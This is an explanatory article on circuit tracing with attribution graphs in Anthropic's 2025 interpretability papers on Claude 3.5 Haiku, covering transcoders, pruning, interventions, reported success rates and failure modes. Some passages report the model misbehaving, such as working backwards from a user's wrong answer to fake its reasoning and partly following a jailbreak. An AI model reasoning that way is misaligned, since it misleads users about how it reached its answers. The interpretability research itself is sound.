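# How often circuit tracing fails on frontier language models, and how the failures are reported

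## How does circuit tracing turn a model's computation into a graph?

Circuit tracing is a method for finding which internal steps led a language model to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computation inside neural networks in terms people can understand. The method produces a graph with a node for each piece of the computation and an arrow, or edge, wherever one piece influences another. Anthropic published it in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and tests it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

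One of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", illustrates the whole procedure. Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it could have seen similar sentences so often in training that "Dallas" near "capital" is enough to produce "Austin", without using Texas at all. The answer is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

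### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and it produces longer answers one token at a time. After the Dallas prompt, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%.

The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers move information from one position to another. For example, they can bring information from "Dallas" and "capital" to "is", the last word of the Dallas prompt. For each position, an attention layer computes a set of weights that determine how much it copies from each earlier position, and these weights make up the attention pattern. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using many simple units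 called neurons. Each neuron responds to some combination of its inputs and adds something to the residual stream.

Trying to explain a model by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron plays a part in several seemingly unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. A graph of neurons would therefore have nodes that nobody could label with a clear meaning.

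### Replacing neurons with features

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using units called features, which are easier to name. Each feature is active on few inputs and often stands for a concept. For example, one feature in Haiku's transcoder responds to phrases meaning "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian.

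A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, where it computes a weighted sum of the numbers it finds. That sum is the feature's pre-activation. Below a threshold the feature stays off and contributes nothing; above it, the pre-activation becomes the feature's activation. An active feature then contributes to the output of the MLP in its own layer and, with a separate set of weights for each, to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer n is thus a sum over the features of layer n and every layer before it:

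ŷ(n) = W(1→n)·a(1) + W(2→n)·a(2) + … + W(n→n)·a(n)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→n) holds the weights with which they write to layer n. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the real MLP layers' output, plus a penalty on active features that keeps most of them off at any moment. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on a given token.

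Graphs are shorter when features can write to all later layers. Models often amplify the same signal in layer after layer, so training a separate transcoder for each layer produces chains of nearly identical features. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. Researchers also choose how many features to train and how sparse to make them. The team aimed for active features in the low hundreds per token because early trials with their graph viewer suggested that such graphs were readable.

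Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces the replacement model. It adds the transcoder's reconstruction to the residual stream wherever an MLP would add its output, and its attention layers run as usual. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original, and its errors compound because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

### Holding one prompt still

To match the original model more closely, the researchers build a local replacement model that holds for only one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record its internal activity. They again replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, but now fix the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps (divisions that keep the residual stream at a manageable scale) at their recorded values. At every token position and layer, they then add the difference between the real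 MLP's output and the transcoder's.

In the graph, these differences appear as error nodes. Each error node holds the part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce at one position and layer, and it has no interpretation. It can influence later nodes but has no incoming edges, so a researcher tracing a path backwards can't go past it.

With the error terms included, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt. This would be true even with a badly trained transcoder, which would just leave more of the computation in error nodes, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. How much of the computation is in error nodes in practice has to be measured.

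Holding attention weights fixed keeps the rest of the arithmetic simple. Suppose an attention layer, at the position of "is", copies from "Dallas" with a weight of 0.3. In the original model, that weight depends on the contents of the residual stream at both positions. If a researcher doubled a Dallas feature, the weight might stay at 0.3 or shift to 0.5 or 0.1, so the effect on later features might not be proportional to the change. With the weight held at 0.3, doubling the feature exactly doubles its contribution. Normalisation is held fixed for the same reason, and the transcoder has already removed the MLP neurons, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold.

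Between any two active features there is then a single number, w(s→t), that gives the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t per unit of activation. It adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and through attention copying, leaving out routes that pass through another feature. The weight of the edge in the graph is that number times the source's activation:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

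A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a Texas feature receives 6 from Dallas features, 1 from features for the word "state", 2 from error nodes and −1 from another feature. Its pre-activation is 8, so if its threshold is 3, the feature is active with a value of 8. The graph accounts for all of that value, but a quarter of it comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The sum is exact for this one prompt, with its attention patterns held fixed.

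This leaves attention itself unexplained. The graph can show how much information about Dallas reached the word "is", but not why the attention layers moved it there. On some prompts, that is what needs explaining, and the method fails.

Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, which has a node for each input token, each feature active at each token position, each error term, and each of the most likely output tokens. To compute the edges, a program starts at a target node and works backwards through the frozen model to find how much every earlier node contributes to it, then repeats this for the next target. Each graph covers one output token on one prompt. A ten-word answer would need a graph for each of its tokens, and a prompt about Oakland would need a separate graph from the one about Dallas.

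### Pruning, labels and supernodes

Once the transcoder exists, computing the graph requires no judgement, so two researchers with the same model, transcoder and prompt would get the same graph. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, too many for a person to read.

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The procedure of Ameisen and colleagues replaces every edge weight by its absolute value and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, which turns them into shares. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If Texas features supply 0.3 of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", and that feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the output node, the path counts for 0.12. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With A as the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of every length is

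B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then cuts the edges among them in a similar way, at about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in five hundred. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph manageable. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% leaves 236 nodes, the default of 80% leaves 55, and 70% leaves 27.

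Researchers then interpret the remaining features. For each one, they look at snippets of public text on which it is most active, other snippets on which it is less active, and the output tokens it directly promotes. They sometimes started from labels proposed by an automated pipeline, but found human labels more reliable. Choosing a label takes judgment. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph responds to landmarks in central Texas, so the snippets alone would suggest a label about Texas. But Lindsey and colleagues grouped it with the "say Austin" features because its most relevant property on this prompt is that it promotes the token "Austin". Researchers can also make mistakes, even on a subject as clear as arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented the combination "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

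There are still too many labelled features, and many overlap. Each Texas feature in the Dallas graph covers some narrower Texas-related context rather than Texas in general. Because these features all play the same role on this prompt, the researchers merge them by hand into a supernode, a group of related features under one label. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of groupings they needed, and they call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". The diagrams in the papers show only part of the pruned graph, and often leave out parts that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features that amount to "this is a math problem".

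The simplified Dallas graph has six supernodes. Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate the Texas features. In parallel, features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital ("say a capital"). The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through the "say Austin" features. Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". On this evidence, the model uses both the two-step path through Texas and a shortcut.

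### Testing the graph by intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test whether it also holds for Haiku by intervening on Haiku itself. They set a group of features to a new activation, add the resulting difference to the model's MLP outputs, and measure the effect on later features and on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before they saw the results.

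Inhibiting the Dallas features, at minus twice their normal activation, lowered the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features instead led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

In the most telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped features between prompts. They traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a matching graph in which California features occupy the place of the Texas ones. On the Dallas prompt, they then set the Texas features to minus twice their activation and switched on the California features at twice theirs. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Features for Georgia, from a prompt about Savannah, gave "Atlanta" at 78%. Features for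 the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople" at 93%, but only when injected at eight times their activation. Features for British Columbia and China needed the same strength. The researchers suggest that features for places other than U.S. states may fit less naturally into the circuit (the set of connected features behind a behaviour) that was active on the original prompt.

The swap is good evidence that the Texas step matters in Haiku itself, because the answer changed even though the Dallas features stayed active and the shortcut was still available. It is weaker evidence of how much each route contributes to the answer without intervention, because pushing the Texas features below zero and the California features above their normal level disturbs the model more than exchanging one state for the other would.

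These tests also involve judgement. Ameisen and colleagues write that their choice of intervention strengths is somewhat ad hoc, and that setting features to zero often changes too little to alter the prediction. They also have to choose the range of layers over which to apply the change, and in several experiments they chose the range with the largest effect. Because they keep attention patterns fixed during the test too, the direct effect of one feature on another is already computed in the graph, so the test agrees with the graph by construction up to the last layer of the intervention. The informative results are the effects on features two or more steps away and, above all, on the model's output. These tests are too coarse to show whether the whole graph, and not only its main paths, matches the mechanism of the original model.

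### What an outsider can see of a closed model

Every step above requires access to the inside of the model. Training the transcoder requires recordings of the model's activity on billions of tokens, about 16 billion in the largest run for Haiku. Computing the edges requires backward passes through the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and interventions overwrite its activity in mid-computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, meaning that only its developer, Anthropic, has access to its weights and internal activity. Outside users can only send it text and receive text back, so they can check that it answers "Austin" but not whether it represents "Texas" along the way.

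Ameisen and colleagues did share guidance on training transcoders, pseudocode for pruning and the source code of their graph viewer, and both papers come with interactive graphs. A reader can open the Dallas graph, click on a feature to see the text snippets where it is active and the tokens it promotes, follow its strongest edges in either direction, and group nodes differently than Anthropic did. That is enough to dispute a label or a supernode. The labels in the viewer need checking, since Lindsey and colleagues call them very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail. The public viewer is a simplified version of the internal one and lacks some of its analysis tools.

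The graphs are fixed in advance, so readers cannot try the Dallas prompt with different wording, run a feature on their own text, or repeat the swap at another strength.

An open model, whose weights anyone can download, makes all of that possible. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that computes, displays and tests attribution graphs, and used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found Texas features there too. When they inhibited these and switched on California features, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, while "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing jointly for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, also found the shortcut from Dallas to Austin in Gemma. They counted more than 7,000 graphs that people had made on Neuronpedia,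 a public website where people can run the method without programming. Hanna and colleagues say that labelling features and making supernodes are still "highly manual processes" in their library.

For Haiku, Anthropic still chooses the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues show a few graphs to illustrate where the method fails, but Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "success cases". Outsiders can examine each case study closely but cannot count the failed attempts.

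## What did Anthropic say about its success rate on Claude 3.5 Haiku?

In the introduction to their paper of 27 March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic write that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the share is "difficult to quantify precisely". This implies that the method did not give them satisfying insight on roughly three-quarters of the prompts.

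Anthropic gives the success rate before any results, in a short passage on the paper's approach and its limitations. In the same passage, it warns that even its successful examples capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". It calls the examples "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what its tools can detect. It also calls them "existence proofs", meaning that each one is evidence that a mechanism operates in one context but doesn't show how common the mechanism is. For example, Anthropic thinks it likely that Haiku plans ahead in more poems than the few presented, but says it does not mean to claim this.

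"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" refers readers to a later section for the causes of failure and to a companion paper for a more systematic evaluation. The later section describes the kinds of prompt that defeat the method but gives no rates for them. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model for their 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. They sampled prompts and target tokens at random from an open dataset, and excluded easy tokens by keeping only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but it measures how well a transcoder imitates a small model, not how often the method succeeds on Haiku. A transcoder could imitate a model well and still produce graphs that nobody can follow.

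Lindsey and colleagues argue that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method's value, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on what scientists discover with it. This is reasonable for claims that a mechanism exists. The Texas swap is evidence of a Texas step on the Dallas prompt, however many other prompts the team gave up on. But someone who wants to know whether the method will work on the next prompt needs a success rate and an explanation of what it measures.

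### What the quarter leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues do not say how many prompts they tried or how they chose them. They also do not say who judged the results, what counted as satisfying, or whether a reworded second attempt counted as a new prompt. They do not break down the success rate by kind of prompt.

The number of prompts matters because five successes in 20 and 500 in 2,000 are both a quarter, but five in 20 could easily be luck. The choice of prompts probably matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tracing method explains 80% of short factual prompts like the Dallas one and 5% of multiple-choice questions. If one team tries it on 110 factual prompts and 40 multiple-choice questions, it explains 88 and 2, or 60% of the 150. If another team tries it on 10 factual prompts and 140 multiple-choice questions, it explains 8 and 7, or 10%. Both teams counted correctly,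 and their rates differ only because they chose different mixes of prompts.

We can't tell from an overall success rate of 25% how often a method works on a particular kind of prompt. Suppose one method explains 64 of 80 factual prompts and 11 of 220 multiple-choice questions, while another explains a quarter of the prompts of every kind. Both succeed 25% of the time overall, but on a new factual prompt, we should expect the first to succeed 80% of the time and the second 25%.

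Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, or roughly a paragraph, so the prompts they tried on Haiku were presumably almost all short. The one-quarter success rate therefore has little bearing on long documents or conversations. Even among short prompts, their selection could have raised or lowered the rate. They may have picked prompts they expected to work, but they may also have spent many attempts on difficult behaviours, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse), because a success there would be more interesting.

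The standard for success is also uncertain. "Satisfying insight" is a judgement, and since the graphs gave the insight to "us", the people judging were probably the researchers who had built the method. One researcher might be satisfied by a plausible path through the graph, and another only after an intervention on Haiku had changed the answer as the graph predicted. A correct graph could also be unsatisfying. If Haiku had simply memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", an accurate graph would show little besides direct edges from those words to the answer, and it is not clear whether the team would have counted that as a success. Elsewhere in the paper, the team acknowledges relying on its own impressions. It says the case studies turned up mechanisms it wouldn't have guessed, but notes that it did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

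Counting retries differently could also change the rate a great deal. Suppose each wording of a question has a 25% chance of yielding a satisfying graph, and a researcher tries three wordings. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

The success rate for the same work would then be 25% per prompt or 58% per question. In practice the wordings would not be independent. If the method fails on one wording of a question, it will often fail on another, so the real difference would be smaller. "Prompts we've tried" suggests a count per prompt, but the phrase is too loose to be sure.

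### How much work went into each prompt

A success rate also depends on how long people try before giving up. Lindsey and colleagues give times mostly for graphs that worked out. They say that when the method works, a trained person can pick out the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though testing it by intervention takes longer.

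The graphs in the paper are heavily pruned and labeled, and Anthropic asks readers to imagine an unlabeled one ten times the size. It writes that working through such a graph by hand can take a team member more than an hour, and that for longer or more complex prompts, understanding "can be out of reach entirely". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a blog post published the same day for a general audience, gives an estimate of "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. The two estimates are compatible if the longer one includes testing, but Anthropic does not say what it covers.

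None of these times is for failed prompts, so they don't show how long researchers spend per success. Suppose a successful trace takes an hour and a half, and three others fail for each one that succeeds. If researchers drop each bad graph after ten minutes, they spend about two hours per success. If they work on the bad graphs for as long as the good ones, they spend six. Some of the graphs dropped after ten minutes might have become successes with more work, so a more patient team could report a higher rate with the same method.

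### Poems, and two reasons for finding nothing

Lindsey and colleagues also give a rate for one mechanism, planning a rhyme in advance. They asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph had features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they switched on a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* retold the rabbit example for general readers.

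The team found planned-word features of this kind in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest two possible reasons for not finding them in the rest. The transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, so the method missed Haiku's planning, or Haiku may not always plan.

The figure of one half cannot separate these reasons. If the features never suggest a plan that isn't there, then

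share of poems with planned-word features = share in which Haiku plans × share of those plans that the transcoder can represent

A figure of about 50% could mean that Haiku plans in every poem and the transcoder catches half of the plans (1.0 × 0.5). It could also mean that Haiku plans in half of its poems and the transcoder catches every plan (0.5 × 1.0), or that both shares are about 70% (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Concluding that Haiku plans half of its poems assumes a perfect transcoder.

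The researchers do state the sample for another experiment. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" and for "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, about 35 of 50 attempts worked. So Haiku can usually write towards a planned word if it has one. This makes it only slightly more plausible that Haiku also plans in some of the poems where the graphs showed no plan, because following a plan that a researcher has inserted is different from forming one. A larger transcoder would be a more direct test. If it revealed planned words in poems where the original showed none, the original had missed at least some plans.

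The "about a quarter" figure should be read differently from the findings on poems. In the poems, the researchers were looking for a specific mechanism, so not finding it could be the correct result. For prompts in general, they were asking how Haiku arrived at a particular output, which always has some answer. Each prompt without satisfying insight is therefore one where the method missed at least part of what Haiku did, unless the graph was accurate but uninteresting.

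Lindsey and colleagues also describe failed tests, in which an intervention on Haiku contradicted the graph. In one case, the graph suggested that activating a feature for unknown names would make Haiku decline to answer, but Haiku didn't decline. They write that such failures were "uncommon across our case studies", but give no number. They had already chosen those case studies as successes, so the statement doesn't show how often graphs would mislead people on prompts in general. They did try to limit one bias, toward cases whose tests came out well, by running the interventions only after picking the case studies.

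### Who heard about it

Anthropic chose to publish the estimate, although the paper's results would have looked more impressive without it. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues write that in "many cases" their graphs are "essentially useless" because they don't explain attention. They show examples but don't estimate how often this happens.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their work as unusual in drawing graphs for individual prompts, while earlier research mostly looked for the circuit behind a model's performance on a whole task. With a single task, researchers can check a proposed circuit against as many of the task's prompts as they like. A paper on one task would leave out how many other tasks the researchers tried to explain and gave up on.

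Anthropic's blog post leaves out the success rate of about a quarter. Anthropic does say there that "our method only captures a fraction of the total computation performed by Claude", even on short, simple prompts. But that describes how much of the computation a trace reveals on a given prompt, and a reader could accept it and still believe that the method gives a useful partial answer every time. Anthropic also writes that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", without mentioning that Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems and declined to generalise. It describes the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", whereas Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample. The post does link to both papers, and the caveats are on the first screens of the longer one.

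Anthropic also posted *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One commenter there welcomed the fact that the team had measured how good its feature explanations were, but found the results "slightly concerning", pointing to an error rate of around 10% on a test that involved sorting text examples by feature. This concern is about whether the nodes are labeled correctly, and it would apply even if the method worked on every prompt.

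*EIS XIII* (2024) had already criticised Anthropic's publicity for its May 2024 research on finding features. It argued that the way the company presented its interpretability work had directly led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved, and seemed to have led to a policy memo that treated it as already solved. These are one person's judgements about cause and effect, and hard to check. The discussion of *EIS XIII* on LessWrong includes a concession that the researchers "do a good job of noting what remains to be accomplished", and a complaint that the public and people in government came away with the wrong impression anyway. The same could happen with Anthropic's March 2025 publications, because the research paper gave the success rate but the blog post described only the successes.

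## On which prompts does circuit tracing fail, and why?

Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which their graphs gave them no insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku: (1) the answer comes from reasoning with no single decisive token, (2) the prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens, (3) the model goes through a long chain of internal steps, (4) the prompt contains obscure names or garbled wording, (5) the researchers want to know why Haiku did not do something, or (6) Haiku copied its answer from earlier in the prompt. Some of these failures occur because a graph takes a person too long to read, and others because the method discards information before it draws the graph, so fixing one often does not fix the others.

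### Reasoning with no decisive token

An attribution graph explains one output token, so it works best when the rest of the answer depends on that token. In one successful case study, a user asked Haiku for floor(5 × cos(23423)) and claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine, but it wrote out working that put it at about 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 is 4. Everything after the "8" is easy arithmetic, so the answer depends on that token. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "8" depended on features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5, which showed that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer.

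Many answers have no single token whose graph would explain them. Suppose Haiku writes four paragraphs comparing two job offers and then recommends the second. The word "second" may only restate a preference that built up over the comparison, and its graph would lead back to those paragraphs without explaining them. Researchers could trace every token, but a 400-token answer would need 400 graphs, which is ten weeks of work at an hour each, and they would then have to combine the 400 explanations into one.

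*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes tracing only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and building a compact graph for each sentence. This takes far less work, but the explanation depends on the choice of tokens.

### Prompts of more than about a hundred tokens

The limit of about a hundred tokens is partly an engineering problem. With an average of 235 active features per token, a 100-token prompt has about 23,500 active features, and a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000. Edges connect pairs of nodes, so a prompt ten times as long can have up to a hundred times as many edges.

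More efficient software could presumably raise the limit. But Lindsey and colleagues expect longer prompts to produce graphs with more steps, and they think some of this complexity is inherent to the model. Pruning and better displays can only remove the rest.

### Long chains of internal steps

Haiku can also take many internal steps to produce a single token. The Dallas prompt needs two, and longer chains are harder to trace because the method loses information at each step. Suppose features supply 80% of the input at every step and error nodes supply the rest. A researcher can then trace 0.8² = 64% of the influence on the answer back through two steps, but only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% through five.

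In practice the error probably grows too, since Lindsey and colleagues say that the replacement model is less accurate on complicated prompts that require many steps. They chose prompts simple enough to avoid this problem, but report that error nodes contribute significantly even to the graphs for those prompts.

### Obscure names and garbled wording

A transcoder can represent a concept only if it has learned a feature for it, and it is less likely to have learned one for an obscure person or place. Haiku may still have information about that person or place, but the activity that represents it ends up in error nodes, leaving little in the graph to interpret.

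Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example. They asked Haiku to write malware, an office macro that searches for passwords, but scrambled much of the request with random capitals and misplaced letters. Haiku refused. The graph has features related to refusal where Haiku's reply begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to the request. The graph therefore can't show whether Haiku deciphered the request and recognised it as harmful or just reacted to the strange spelling, in which case it would also refuse a scrambled request for a cake recipe.

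Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by this, since the prompt is so unlike ordinary text. But the method can work on unusual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues traced a jailbreak in which Haiku began to give dangerous instructions, and found competing circuits for complying and for refusing.

A larger transcoder would leave fewer gaps, but it would also give researchers more features to label and group by hand, because features become narrower as transcoders grow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features were less general in larger transcoders.

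### Why the model did not do something

Researchers often want to know why a model failed to do something, such as refuse a harmful request. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to this because they show only active features, and a model can give an answer because some feature was inactive.

Circuit tracing can miss part of why Haiku answers a factual question, because its graphs leave out inactive features. In a conversation, features for the assistant's role activate "can't answer" features, so Haiku declines by default. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names inhibit the "can't answer" features and Haiku responds. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 6 from the assistant features and −5 from the features for known names. Its pre-activation is 1, so if its threshold is 3, it stays off. The graph for the answer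 "basketball" would show features for Jordan and for sports, but neither the "can't answer" feature nor the inhibition that kept it off.

The researchers found this circuit by comparing similar prompts about Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, and looking for features that were active on at least one of the two. Ameisen and colleagues expect to rely on such pairs in much future work. But a researcher needs some idea of what is missing to write a useful pair, and circuit tracing is attractive because it lets people explore without a hypothesis. Without a pair, the relevant feature could be any of tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as possible future work, switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones come on.

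### Copied answers and the attention gap

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the earlier word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that Haiku copied the name, which we could have guessed, but not why it copied that word rather than "visiting" or "sad".

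The reason is missing because of how the method treats attention. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and have their own attention patterns. A head's computation has two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines where the head looks. Let x(q) be the residual stream at position q, where the head is collecting information, and x(k) the residual stream at a position k that it could collect from. The head multiplies x(q) by a matrix W_Q to get a query and x(k) by a matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

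score(q,k) = (W_Q·x(q)) · (W_K·x(k))

Leaving out a scaling constant, a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight(q,k) = exp(score(q,k)) / Σⱼ exp(score(q,j))

The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies from the places it looks at:

output(q) = Σₖ weight(q,k) · W_O·W_V·x(k)

The local replacement model holds the attention weight, weight(q,k), fixed, so the graph still shows what the head copies as edges. But the calculation no longer includes the attention scores, so a feature that affects the answer only by raising a score gets no edge for that effect.

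In the Aunt Sally prompt, the second "Aunt" matters because it leads the attention head to attend to the word that followed the first "Aunt". Researchers call this induction and the heads that do it induction heads. Earlier methods could explain induction in small models made only of attention layers, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs might be seen as "a kind of regression".

The gap also affects graphs that the researchers consider successful. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph gives the word "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly to the attention patterns. In the cosine example, the graph shows that Haiku used the user's 4 but not why it attended to the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features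 related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or using hints may be involved.

### Choosing between options

We can guess what the Aunt Sally graph leaves out. Multiple-choice questions are a more serious problem because the choice itself can happen in attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, offering 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C, and Haiku answered B. In the graph, the main reason was a feature active on the tokens following "(B)", and there was also a more direct path from the letter itself. The graph therefore shows that Haiku said B because it attended to option B, but not how it picked out 1945 as the right year.

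The team then investigated by hand and found three features that appear to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The team proposed that Haiku copies the letter B onto the token "1945", marks that token as a correct answer, and then attends to marked tokens when it has to respond. They couldn't test this with their graphs, and they note that Haiku might instead use an internal tag to link "B" to "1945" and attend straight to the letter. They suspect that attention plays the central role on "a wide variety of prompts".

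### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to put the missing computation back. They train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the residual stream at one layer as a sum of sparsely active features. An attention score is a product of two residual streams, so if each of them is a sum of features, the score can be multiplied out:

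score(q,k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q)·aⱼ(k)·Mᵢⱼ + terms involving biases or errors

Here aᵢ(q) is the activation of feature i at the query position, aⱼ(k) is the activation of feature j at the key position, and Mᵢⱼ is a fixed number for each pair that depends on the head's weights. The researchers list the terms by size to see which pairs of features drew the head's attention to the key position, a method they call QK attribution. With 200 active features on each side, a score would have 40,000 terms, so the method is useful only if a few dominate.

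Researchers also need to know which heads carried the information for each edge, and this is hard in the original graphs. If a model has 20 heads per layer and an edge crosses five layers, the signal can pass through any of the 20 heads or skip them all at each layer, which makes 21⁵ routes, or more than four million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Several heads in that layer can still contribute to the same edge, but researchers can compute each head's share because no route runs through a chain of heads. The drawback is that sparse autoencoders, unlike transcoders, don't replace the MLP layers. Influence through an MLP is therefore no longer proportional to the source feature's activation, and an edge may be hard to interpret or hold only for that exact prompt.

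On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new method shows that the important heads combine two rules, attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. It also shows that "Sally" comes to count as an aunt's name because earlier heads connect first names with preceding titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, and Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads constant, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

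On the World War II question, the heads that choose the option respond to "correct answer" features in the keys, and more strongly when the context calls for an answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. They could only partly trace where the "correct answer" features came from. The inputs included features for the question and for 1945 as the end of the war, but error nodes hid the information arriving from other tokens. The graph now explains how Haiku turned a judgement about 1945 into the letter B, but only part of how it made that judgement.

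Which heads carry an edge can matter as much as which features it connects, but the original graphs can't show this because they add up the contributions of all heads. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected it to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The features on "banana" differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the answers. Instead, one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Adding a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and suppressing a "yellow" one changed "Yes" to "No".

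### What later work on attention heads found

QK attribution explains the score a head gives each token, but the head's attention to a token also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 5, 2 and 2. After softmax, the first gets 91% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 5, the first token's share drops to 49%, although its own score hasn't changed. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore need to explain why it didn't attend to another. The scores for the other tokens are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

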